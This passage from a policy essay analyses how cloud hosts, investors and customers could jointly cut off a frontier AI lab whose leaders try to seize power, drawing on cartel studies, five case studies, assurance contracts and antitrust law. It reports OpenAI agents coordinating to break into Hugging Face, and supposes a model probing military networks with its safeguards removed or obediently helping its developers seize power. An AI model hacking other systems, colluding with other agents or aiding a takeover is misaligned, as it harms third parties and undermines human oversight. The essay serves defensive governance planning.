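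Hosts would spot a broken promise more easily than most cartels do, because they would have agreed to supply nothing and wouldn't need to work out whether a competitor had sold slightly too much. Large cloud deals are also hard to hide. SpaceX and Anthropic each published the main terms of their lease in a prospectus. A host that took on most of a lab's work would need tens of thousands of chips, and other customers would notice that they couldn't rent them.

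A host could more easily hide a smaller breach, such as letting the lab use more machines under an old contract or renting them to a front company. Companies also publish prospectuses too rarely for them to help in a crisis, and a competitor relying on them could have learned of the changes to the SpaceX lease months late.

Compensation made the clearest difference to whether cartels lasted. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members that sold less than their share, and in any given year these were about a seventh as likely as the others to break up on their own. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that was well above its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. This removed much of the gain from cheating, though members that trusted each other enough to agree to such an arrangement might have stayed together anyway.

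Hosts could use the same idea. In the four-host example, the one host that can safely stay could pay 2.5 to each of the three that leave. All four would then lose 7.5, and it would no longer matter which of them stayed. A host with more orders than it could fill could also rent the machines that a departing host had withdrawn from the lab. The rent would compensate the departing host, and the lab would be unable to use the machines. No such arrangement is known, and competition law might forbid one.

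Active trade associations also helped cartels last. Each year, cartels that used one were less than a quarter as likely as others to break up on their own, probably because it gave them somewhere to talk and settle disputes. Without such a place, hosts could easily disagree about whether the lab was rogue, who should leave first and when it would be safe to return. Members can defect soon after a negotiation fails. In February 2005 a cartel of wax producers met in Hamburg and couldn't agree on prices, and by mid-March one of them, Shell, had asked the European Commission for leniency.

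Cartels are also more likely to break up when a member is in financial trouble. When at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, a cartel was more than three times as likely to break up on its own in a given year. The struggling member might not survive long enough to enjoy the cartel's future profits, so it had little reason to wait for them. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study of more than 500 American cartels, found that break-ups were also more common when real interest rates were high. Oracle has large debts, but it isn't in this kind of trouble as long as it can pay the interest. Losing OpenAI's payments might change that, and Oracle's competitors would know this when they asked it to join a withdrawal.

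Outsiders would be the hardest problem to solve by agreement. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and in 1994 the cartel's members decided to give up. Competition from outsiders was enough to make their agreement worthless, even without cheating among members. A newcomer with enough idle machines could likewise make a withdrawal worthless by supplying the lab.

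## Cases in which partners were pressed to cut off a technology company

Cartel members and medieval merchants only partly resemble a lab's partners. Five recent cases are more similar. In each, a technology company depended on outside firms and had given them some reason to leave, and in four of them somebody demanded that those firms leave. None of these companies was a rogue lab, but the cases show how quickly hosts, app stores and customers act, how long they stay away and who replaces them.

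### Parler, January 2021

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, journalists and campaigners pointed to posts on Parler that had called for violence. Politicians and a group of Amazon employees pressed Parler's business partners to drop it, though no government ordered them to. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, for example, publicly asked Apple and Google what they were doing about the app.

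On Friday 8 January Apple gave Parler 24 hours to improve its moderation, and Google removed the app from its store the same evening. On Saturday Apple removed the app too, and Amazon, which ran Parler's servers, announced that it would suspend service on Sunday night. By Monday morning the site was offline. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said that text-message services, email providers and its lawyers had also dropped it.

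The three companies' withdrawals look like one of Granovetter's cascades, but their order doesn't prove it, because all three companies were reacting to the same attack. They also had little need to wait for one another. Amazon could take the site offline by itself, and each app store controlled most new downloads on its own kind of phone. Doubt about what the others would do hardly mattered here, though it could keep a lab's hosts from acting.

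Amazon also had little to lose by dropping Parler. Parler was a tiny customer by Amazon's standards, and Amazon had good contractual grounds, having sent Parler examples of violent posts for weeks. Parler sued on Monday, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Ten days later a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service, noting that Parler had not denied breaking its agreement.

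Parler came back on 15 February, five weeks after it went offline, on the servers of SkySilk, a little-known cloud company in California. Apple readmitted the app in May, after Parler agreed to filter out hate speech on iPhones. Google did not readmit it until September 2022. In the meantime, rivals such as Gab and MeWe reported a rush of new users.

Parler, a network of short posts, needed few machines, so a small host could take over from Amazon. No small host could do that for a frontier lab, which suggests that a complete withdrawal from a lab might last longer than Parler's five weeks. But it would be much harder to bring about, because Oracle would put well over half of its order book at risk by dropping OpenAI, whereas Amazon risked almost nothing by dropping Parler.

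### TikTok, January 2025

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025. If it didn't, American app stores and hosts would have to stop serving the app. Both would face the same penalty for continuing, up to $5,000 for each user who got access through them. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so in theory one company could owe $850 billion.

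At first the threat worked completely. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January. TikTok had warned that its suppliers needed an assurance that the government wouldn't punish them. It didn't get one it considered sufficient, so it switched off its American service on the evening of 18 January. Apple and Google removed the app. Each company faced ruin if it stayed, whether or not the others left, so none had to guess what its competitors would do.

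The next morning, a day before his inauguration, Trump promised on social media that companies helping to keep TikTok running would face no penalty. Oracle, which hosted TikTok's American data, and Akamai, which speeds up the delivery of online content, restored service within hours, ending an outage of about 14 hours. On 20 January Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. But Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, after they had received written assurances from the Justice Department.

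The same law applied to all four companies, but their losses differed. TikTok was an important customer for Oracle, which warned its shareholders in 2024 that losing it could hurt revenue. Apple and Google mainly lost commissions that were small compared with their other income, and people who already had the app could keep using it. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, was also close to Trump and may have trusted his promise more. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons mattered most.

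A penalty influences a company only to the extent that the company expects to pay it. In the four-host example, a fine of 15 makes every host leave if it is sure to be collected, because leaving costs only 10. If hosts think the government has a 50% chance of collecting the fine, they expect to lose 7.5 by staying, so a host that expects the others to stay will stay too. The fine makes such a host leave only if it thinks the chance of collection is above two thirds.

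Oracle must have thought it was very unlikely to have to pay a penalty. Analysts put its revenue from TikTok at less than $1 billion a year, while even a 1% chance of an $850 billion penalty would mean an expected loss of $8.5 billion. Senator Tom Cotton warned on 19 January that companies serving TikTok could still face ruinous liability, and Trump had no legal power over enforcement until the following day. Oracle served TikTok anyway. It benefited in January 2026, when ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a new company and Oracle received 15% of it.

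The case shows that the leaders of a rogue lab could easily weaken a law against helping them, without getting Congress to repeal it, if they had the president's support. If the president publicly promised not to enforce the law, the hosts with the most to lose might return within a day, even if more cautious partners waited for that promise in a letter.

### Grok, January 2026

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X had dealt with the problem. More than two dozen campaign groups made the same demand a few days later.

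Both stores have rules against such material, but Apple and Google left both apps in place, whatever they may have told xAI in private. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks. X first limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The same two companies had dropped Parler within three days, so their rules alone can't explain why they didn't act this time. Parler was a small network with few powerful friends, while X had hundreds of millions of users and an owner who was rich, well connected and quick to sue. Musk's companies were already suing Apple, claiming it favoured ChatGPT in its store, and removing Grok would have given them a new argument. X's concessions also gave the stores a reason to wait, and each could point out that the other hadn't acted either.

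Many lawyers would consider a clear breach of contract the safest ground for dropping a lab. Parler's breach protected Amazon in court, but the app stores had similar grounds for dropping Grok and didn't use them. A breach therefore makes it easier for partners to leave but doesn't make them want to.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A few weeks later the US government put far more pressure on the partners of another frontier lab, Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives a largely undisputed account of how the quarrel began. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military and its contractors use its model, Claude, "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance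 of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (*The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’*, 2026).

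The Anthropic case is evidence only of how partners behave when a powerful customer, here the government, presses them to leave. Anthropic was not a rogue lab. The government was penalising it for refusing contract terms, and many of its partners thought it was right to refuse.

#### Who left and who stayed

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have caused an almost complete withdrawal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. They also supplied Anthropic with computing capacity, owned part of the company or had promised to invest in it, and resold Claude to their own customers. If all three had obeyed, Anthropic would probably have lost most of its capacity, because SpaceX hadn't yet leased it any machines.

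None of the partners cut Anthropic off. The Pentagon's formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, gave them grounds to stay. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Microsoft said publicly that its lawyers had reached a similar view, and Google and Amazon soon made their own statements. All three kept selling Claude to customers outside defence work. Each statement made it safer for the next company to stay. A cascade of withdrawals works in a similar way, because each departure makes the next one easier.

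Some defence contractors did drop Claude. They had more to fear from the Pentagon than Amazon did, because it provided much of their revenue, and less to lose by leaving Anthropic, because they could switch to another model fairly easily. Banks followed the same pattern under secondary sanctions, when those that needed dollar accounts left Iran and the Bank of Kunlun stayed.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's deadline. Shortly before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits. He said the contract respected them, though he later admitted the timing had looked opportunistic. So even a competitor that publicly agreed with Anthropic took over the business almost at once. This is a small example of backfilling, since the contract Anthropic had won in July 2025 was worth at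 most $200 million over two years.

SpaceX, itself a large military contractor, leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026. Judge Lin had already granted a preliminary injunction against Hegseth's ban, which presumably made the decision easier, but the Pentagon still regarded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under a second law.

The Pentagon also undermined its own demand by continuing to rely on Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. A government that depended on a rogue lab's models would likewise undermine its own demand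 that others give them up.

#### Losses and investors

Anthropic told the appeals court in March that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. By October it estimated that the label had cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. No court has set damages, according to Adevărul's Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

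If the estimate is right, Anthropic mostly lost growth it would otherwise have had. Its revenue still more than doubled in the quarter after the Pentagon imposed the label. The journalist Barbara Booth reported that the dispute had helped the company's brand with consumers, and that its coding assistant was already bringing in billions of dollars a year.

Few if any large investors seem to have left. Some reportedly urged Amodei to calm the dispute, which is what Hirschman called voice, and others spoke up for the company. A group that included the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed an appeals court brief supporting Anthropic. So did four technology trade associations whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Trade associations helped cartels hold together, and here they let competing companies support a lab without any of them confronting the Pentagon alone.

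Investors also kept investing. Amazon invested another $5 billion in April. In November, with the label still in force, Anthropic raised about $80 billion by selling shares to the public. The day after trading began, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker reports that the shares were trading at around $87.63 that morning, down from a close of $97.17 the day before. They were already falling, so it isn't clear how much his remarks contributed, and they were still above the $83 offering price.

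#### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure. She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond the law he relied on, and described his ban on contractors as a "secondary boycott". In her view, the government had not acted as though it feared sabotage. It had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, had kept negotiating with the company after announcing the label, and was still discussing the use of its Mythos model.

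Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* reports that the judge set aside both the label and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The government's appeal was still open in October.

The Pentagon had separately labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under another law. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that label, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the conduct of a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the relevant question under the law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply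 Chain Risk* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore stop contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but not from dealing with Anthropic in other ways. The September ruling doesn't bind the rest of the government, and officials disagree about the company. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that the commerce secretary had said "We trust Anthropic" a day before Michael insisted that the label stood.

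Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### What the dispute does to future warnings

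A government's warning that a lab is dangerous is weaker evidence if the government often says the same about innocent labs. Suppose a cloud provider thinks there is a 2% chance that a lab is rogue, and the government would label 90% of rogue labs dangerous. If the government would also label 1% of innocent labs dangerous, the label should raise the provider's estimate to about 65%. If it would label 10% of innocent labs dangerous, the estimate should rise to only about 16%.

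In the four-host example, 65% is enough for hosts to leave even when they are unsure of one another, but 16% is below the 22.5% they need. A court has found that the government used a national-security label to punish a critic. The next time the government warns about a lab, hosts may reasonably wait for better evidence. A rogue lab would benefit from that delay, and could also claim that it was being punished as a critic, like Anthropic.

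The speed of the courts also matters, because a rogue lab that sued its host for cutting it off might win back its servers while the facts were still in dispute. Anthropic got its preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued and its final ruling in just under six months. Parler sued its host and lost, but a lab with a better contract might win.

### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

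OpenAI disclosed this accident, and its leaders wanted it to stop as much as anyone did. They published a technical report and paused part of the training of their latest models for two weeks. Nobody with power over OpenAI's partners appears to have demanded that the partners withdraw.

There is no public sign that any host, major investor or large customer cut off OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, it said the model would be available through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. ChatGPT still gained paying customers in the third quarter, and OpenAI later raised its revenue forecast for the year. Some customers may have left without announcing it, and these totals would not show their departures.

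Investors became harder to persuade, and in December OpenAI still hadn't completed its reduced funding round. But it was also using up far more cash than it had forecast, which would have made investors hesitate even without the attack.

Partners had little to gain by withdrawing from a lab that was already trying to fix the problem, so their patience doesn't show that they would tolerate a coup. But it suggests that most partners would probably stay and wait for the results of an investigation if a rogue lab's first visible step were an attack on another company's network, and its leaders called it a malfunction, apologised and announced a pause.

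### The five cases compared

None of these cases tests what partners would do if they believed a lab was seizing power. Parler comes closest, because its partners were reacting to an attack on the transfer of power, but they didn't think Parler's managers were trying to take over the government. In all five cases H, the harm that partners would suffer if the company got its way, was small or had little to do with politics. A host that expected to live under a dictator might be much more willing to leave than Oracle was in 2025.

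None of these companies lost several large hosts that had to leave together. Amazon could shut down Parler by itself, a law gave TikTok's suppliers a common deadline, and Anthropic's hosts never began to leave. The cases therefore also don't test whether hosts would stay because they doubted that the others would leave, which is the main obstacle in the four-host example. OpenAI's partners did act together within days during its crisis of November 2023, but to protect their investments.

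Given those limits, the cases suggest that partners leave quickly when the company is a small customer or the penalty for staying looks certain. They look for a reason to stay when the account is valuable and the threat is uncertain.

| Case | Who pressed for a cut-off | Who left, in order | How long it held | Who took the business | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | Politicians, campaigners and Amazon employees | Google, Apple, Amazon, with smaller suppliers over the same days | Five weeks for hosting, four months at Apple, almost 20 months at Google | SkySilk took the hosting; Gab and MeWe gained users | Small account, clear breach of contract and a shocking public event |
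| TikTok, 2025 | Congress, by law | Apple, Google and the hosts, almost together | About 14 hours for hosting, 26 days for the app stores | Nobody for long; the old hosts returned | Fear of penalties, until Trump promised not to enforce them |
| Grok, 2026 | Three senators and campaign groups | Neither app store | It never began | Nobody | Powerful owner, partial concessions and no penalty for the stores |
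| Anthropic, 2026 | The president and the Pentagon | Federal agencies and some defence contractors, but no major host | A judge suspended the wider ban in March; the narrower one still stood in November | OpenAI took defence work | Narrow reading of an unclear order, and valuable business outside defence |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Nobody with power over its partners | No major partner, as far as is known | It never began | Nobody | Disclosed accident that the lab itself was trying to fix |

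## Agreements and laws that could hold a withdrawal together

In all five cases, partners decided what to do only after the trouble had begun. A lab's hosts could instead agree in advance on what would make them leave, who would tell them when that had happened, and what they would owe one another. This would remove much of the guesswork in the four-host example. It could also get them sued, because American courts are suspicious of competitors that agree not to deal with somebody, even for good reasons.

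### Agreeing on a trigger

A credible pause in AI development has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", according to an Anthropic essay that Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A withdrawal needs the same three things. Musk's claim that SpaceX could reclaim its machines from Anthropic falls well short because, as the blog Sensemaker points out, he has never defined "harm humanity" and would apply the standard himself.

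Suppose one of a lab's four cloud providers finds that the lab's newest model has been probing military networks from the provider's servers. The lab says it is testing those networks under a secret government contract. A second provider searches its own records and finds nothing. A former employee says the chief executive had the model's safeguards removed for his own use, but the lab had fired her for leaking documents. The other two providers know only what they have read in the newspapers.

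If the hosts have agreed to leave when the lab's leaders "try to seize power illegitimately", each must decide whether this evidence is enough. Suppose the lab is rogue, and each of four hosts independently has a 60% chance of concluding that it is. Even if every host keeps its promise, the chance that at least three leave is only about 48%. If the lab is innocent and each host has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is rogue, at least three will leave only 3% of the time, but at least one will leave 59% of the time. A host that wants to keep the account can also say that the evidence doesn't convince it, and nobody could prove otherwise.

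A more precise trigger would avoid the question of guilt. The hosts might agree to suspend service if a named inspector asks to see how the lab is using its models and the lab doesn't let the inspector in within 72 hours. The host that found the probing would request the inspection. The lab could still deny everything, but it would lose its servers unless it opened its records, and all four hosts would learn its choice on the same day.

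This trigger can fail too. A well-prepared lab could let the inspector in and show doctored records, which would wrongly reassure the hosts. An innocent lab with a real secret contract might be legally unable to admit an inspector who lacked security clearance.

The hosts could also let the inspector decide whether the lab is rogue. But an inspector who judged no better than a single host would make the worst mistakes more common. All four hosts would leave a rogue lab 60% of the time, but they would also all leave an innocent one 20% of the time. The inspector therefore has to know much more than any one host, which is possible if the hosts and former employees all hand over their evidence. Mistakes would do less harm if suspensions ended after two weeks unless the inspector renewed them.

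### Whether embedded evaluators could give the signal

Frontier labs have begun to let in outsiders who might do this job. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has gone further so far. Six METR employees now have office space there and see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these publicly. But METR can't see customer data or legally privileged information, so it might miss a plot that the company's leaders disguised as work for a government customer.

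In November, OpenAI named four assessors with narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. These projects look for models that disobey their developers, so a model that obediently helped its developers seize power might pass every test.

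The assessors would also struggle to learn of a plot from employees. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that prevent Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

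Employees may be afraid to talk in any case. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

Evaluators could still help hosts by reporting whether they have access. If METR published a weekly line confirming that its access hadn't changed, every host would notice when the line stopped. Apollo's terms already allow it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. But an evaluator can also leave because its contract has ended, so hosts would need to know the end date in advance. And the labs choose their evaluators, so a lab's leaders could prepare for a coup by quietly letting the strictest contract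 expire.

### Pledges that bind only if enough hosts sign

Even with a common signal for when to leave, hosts would be free to stay. They could promise to leave on that signal by signing an assurance contract, which binds its signers only once enough of them have signed. A host that signed before enough others had would lose nothing, because it wouldn't have to leave alone.

The number of signatures required makes a large difference in the four-host example, where each host loses 10 by leaving and 100 if a seizure succeeds, and three departures stop the lab.

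| When the pledge takes effect | Can a host gain by refusing to sign? | Cheapest way for the lab to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Any three hosts have signed | Yes, if the other three sign | Pay two hosts 90 each |
| All four have signed | No | Pay one host 90 |

Requiring all four signatures removes the temptation to free ride, since any host that refuses cancels the pledge. But it also means the lab has to win over only one host to block it. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed an improvement to such pledges: the organiser pays a small bonus to those who signed if the pledge falls short. With this bonus, when all four must sign, each host does better by signing, whatever it expects the others to do.

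The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which had a similar threshold, shows what a holdout can gain. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. A host whose signature could decide the outcome might likewise ask the lab or the other hosts for something in return.

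Hosts may also fear that the lab will punish anyone who signs. *Information Escrows* (2012), by Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, describes a remedy in which a trusted third party keeps each complaint secret until it has received enough matching ones. A host that saw something suspicious could submit its evidence and its pledge this way, and the lab would learn of them only when enough other hosts had done the same.

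Hosts might still break the pledge. To prevent this, each could deposit 15 with a bank, which would give the money to the other hosts if the depositor was still serving the lab a day after the trigger. The deposit would work like a government fine of 15, and a host that stayed would lose it even if the lab won. The lab could offer to reimburse the deposit, but it would then have to pay more to keep each host.

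### Paying hosts that leave and stopping replacements

Compensation makes leaving cheaper for hosts. If a fund repaid a host 8 of the 10 it lost by leaving, the tipping point in the four-host example would fall from about 20% to about 8.5%. The fund would have to refuse payment until the agreed trigger had occurred, because otherwise hosts would use it to drop unprofitable customers.

The difficulty is the amount of money involved. Replacing six months of Oracle's income from OpenAI would take about $30 billion. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined minimum would replace Oracle's income from OpenAI for 12 days. A government could afford more. It could also replace lost income by renting the empty machines for its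 own work, which would keep them away from the lab.

A shared ban on backfilling would be less demanding for the hosts. They could keep the lab as a customer but would promise not to supply anything extra when another host left. If they all kept to the ban, two departures would be enough to stop the lab, so the hosts would need much less trust in one another.

The ban would have to cover capacity that hosts have already promised, because labs have contracts for data centres that don't exist yet. Otherwise a host could supply far more machines next month and claim it was filling an old order. The ban also wouldn't stop a newcomer that hadn't signed, which could keep using the chips it had even if Nvidia refused to sell it new ones.

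### What American law calls a group boycott

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, regardless of their effect. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* argues that which standard courts apply would determine whether an agreement among labs to slow down is upheld. It could also determine whether cloud providers may jointly drop a customer.

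Klor's, a small household appliance shop in San Francisco, claimed that a department store chain with a branch next door had persuaded leading manufacturers not to supply it. The manufacturers replied that customers could buy the same appliances at hundreds of other shops, so the public had suffered no harm. In 1959 the Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that a group boycott could be illegal even if its victim was too small to matter to the economy.

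The court narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a case about a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that had expelled a member. The court reserved automatic condemnation mainly for boycotts by companies that had market power or controlled something the victim needed to compete. A frontier lab's largest hosts might fit that description. Google and Microsoft also sell models that compete with the lab's, so their departure could look like an attempt to destroy a rival.

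Good motives have seldom helped companies defend a joint boycott in court. In the 1930s, the Fashion Originators' Guild organised a boycott of shops that sold copies of its members' dress designs, and it used its own tribunals to decide who had broken its rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, holding that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was too. The Court also objected that the guild was acting like a private government. Cloud providers might face the same objection if they appointed an inspector to judge a lab and then punished the lab together.

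In *Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court answered that the Sherman Act doesn't allow companies to argue that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead therefore doubts that judges would accept safety as a defence for a joint pause in AI development, though he thinks they might be more lenient because the risks of AI are so severe. Cloud providers would have a better argument than the engineers did, because they could say they were opposing a crime rather than competition.

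They might also claim First Amendment protection. In 1982 the court held that the amendment protected a peaceful boycott of white merchants by Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who were demanding equal rights. In 1990 it refused that protection to about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who had stopped accepting court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said they wanted better representation for poor defendants, but they also stood to earn more. A host with no competing model, such as Oracle, might therefore have a stronger claim than Google, which could gain customers if the lab collapsed.

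A lab whose leaders had failed in a coup would make an unsympathetic plaintiff. An innocent lab would be much more dangerous, since it could claim three times its losses and collect the whole sum from any one of the companies that had agreed to leave. Suppose a pivotal host thinks a seizure is 30% likely, and leaving would cost it 10 but prevent an expected loss of 30. If an innocent lab would win 30 from the host in court, the 70% chance that the lab is innocent adds 21 to the expected cost of leaving. The total of 31 is slightly more than the loss prevented, so the host stays.

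Even a weak lawsuit can break up a coalition. In August 2024 Musk's social network X sued a group of advertisers, claiming they had used an industry body, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, to organise a boycott that cost X billions of dollars. Within days the World Federation of Advertisers closed the alliance, saying it lacked the resources to continue. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission allowed two large advertising companies to merge on condition that they didn't join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. A government friendly to a rogue lab could use the same legal theory against cloud providers that dropped the lab.

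### Leaving without an agreement

A company may normally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1919. Several companies may refuse the same customer for similar reasons if they decide separately. When Parler sued Amazon in 2021, one of its claims was that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, but the judge found little evidence of this.

The line is less clear when companies watch one another. In 1939 the court ruled on a letter that a Texas cinema operator had sent to eight film distributors. It named all eight recipients and asked them to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors did much of what he asked, and the court held that it could infer an agreement from this. An open letter from campaigners to four named hosts wouldn't prove a conspiracy, but if the hosts all accepted its terms, they might have to explain why.

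The four-host example increases the antitrust risk. Courts look for signs that a company did something it would have done only if its competitors did the same, and leaving a lab that needs several hosts is that sort of action. An assurance contract would put the condition in writing. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded several large toymakers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. The toymakers were reluctant to give up that business unless their competitors did too, so the retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000 an appeals court upheld the finding that this was an illegal boycott.

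Hosts could reduce the risk by each adding a suspension clause to their contract with the lab, without consulting one another. A lab that wanted to reassure the public could even offer every host the same clause, which might allow suspension whenever METR announced that it had lost access. A host that used the clause wouldn't be breaking its contract, and the lab would have little basis for complaining of a boycott because it had offered the clause itself.

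However, permission to leave would not stop hosts from free riding. The contract could instead require them to leave, and let METR or another outsider enforce the requirement in court. It would also have to forbid the lab and the host from deleting the clause without the outsider's consent, because otherwise whoever had taken over the lab could quickly have it removed.

### Coordinated pausing and the exemption debate

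Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a similar arrangement for labs in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The scheme has several versions, which Felstead ranks by legal risk. Pausing voluntarily under public pressure raises little concern. A formal agreement to pause might be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another's output. A legal duty to pause would largely remove the risk, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

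He also notes that the features that make a pause work, such as commitment, verification and penalties for defection, would prove an agreement existed. The deposits and thresholds that would help hosts would prove the same thing.

By 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei called for labs to slow down together, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of doing so illegally, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Google and SpaceX are also among the hosts that would have to coordinate a withdrawal.

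American officials have offered little beyond advice. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large labs from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited labs to bring him specific concerns. Antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful.

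A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. In March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests related to COVID-19 within seven days, so the agencies can act quickly. But such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill proposed in July 2026 by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt labs that share information about threats. If the bill also covered the labs' cloud providers, it would help them pool evidence about a suspicious lab, but it might not let them act on that evidence together.

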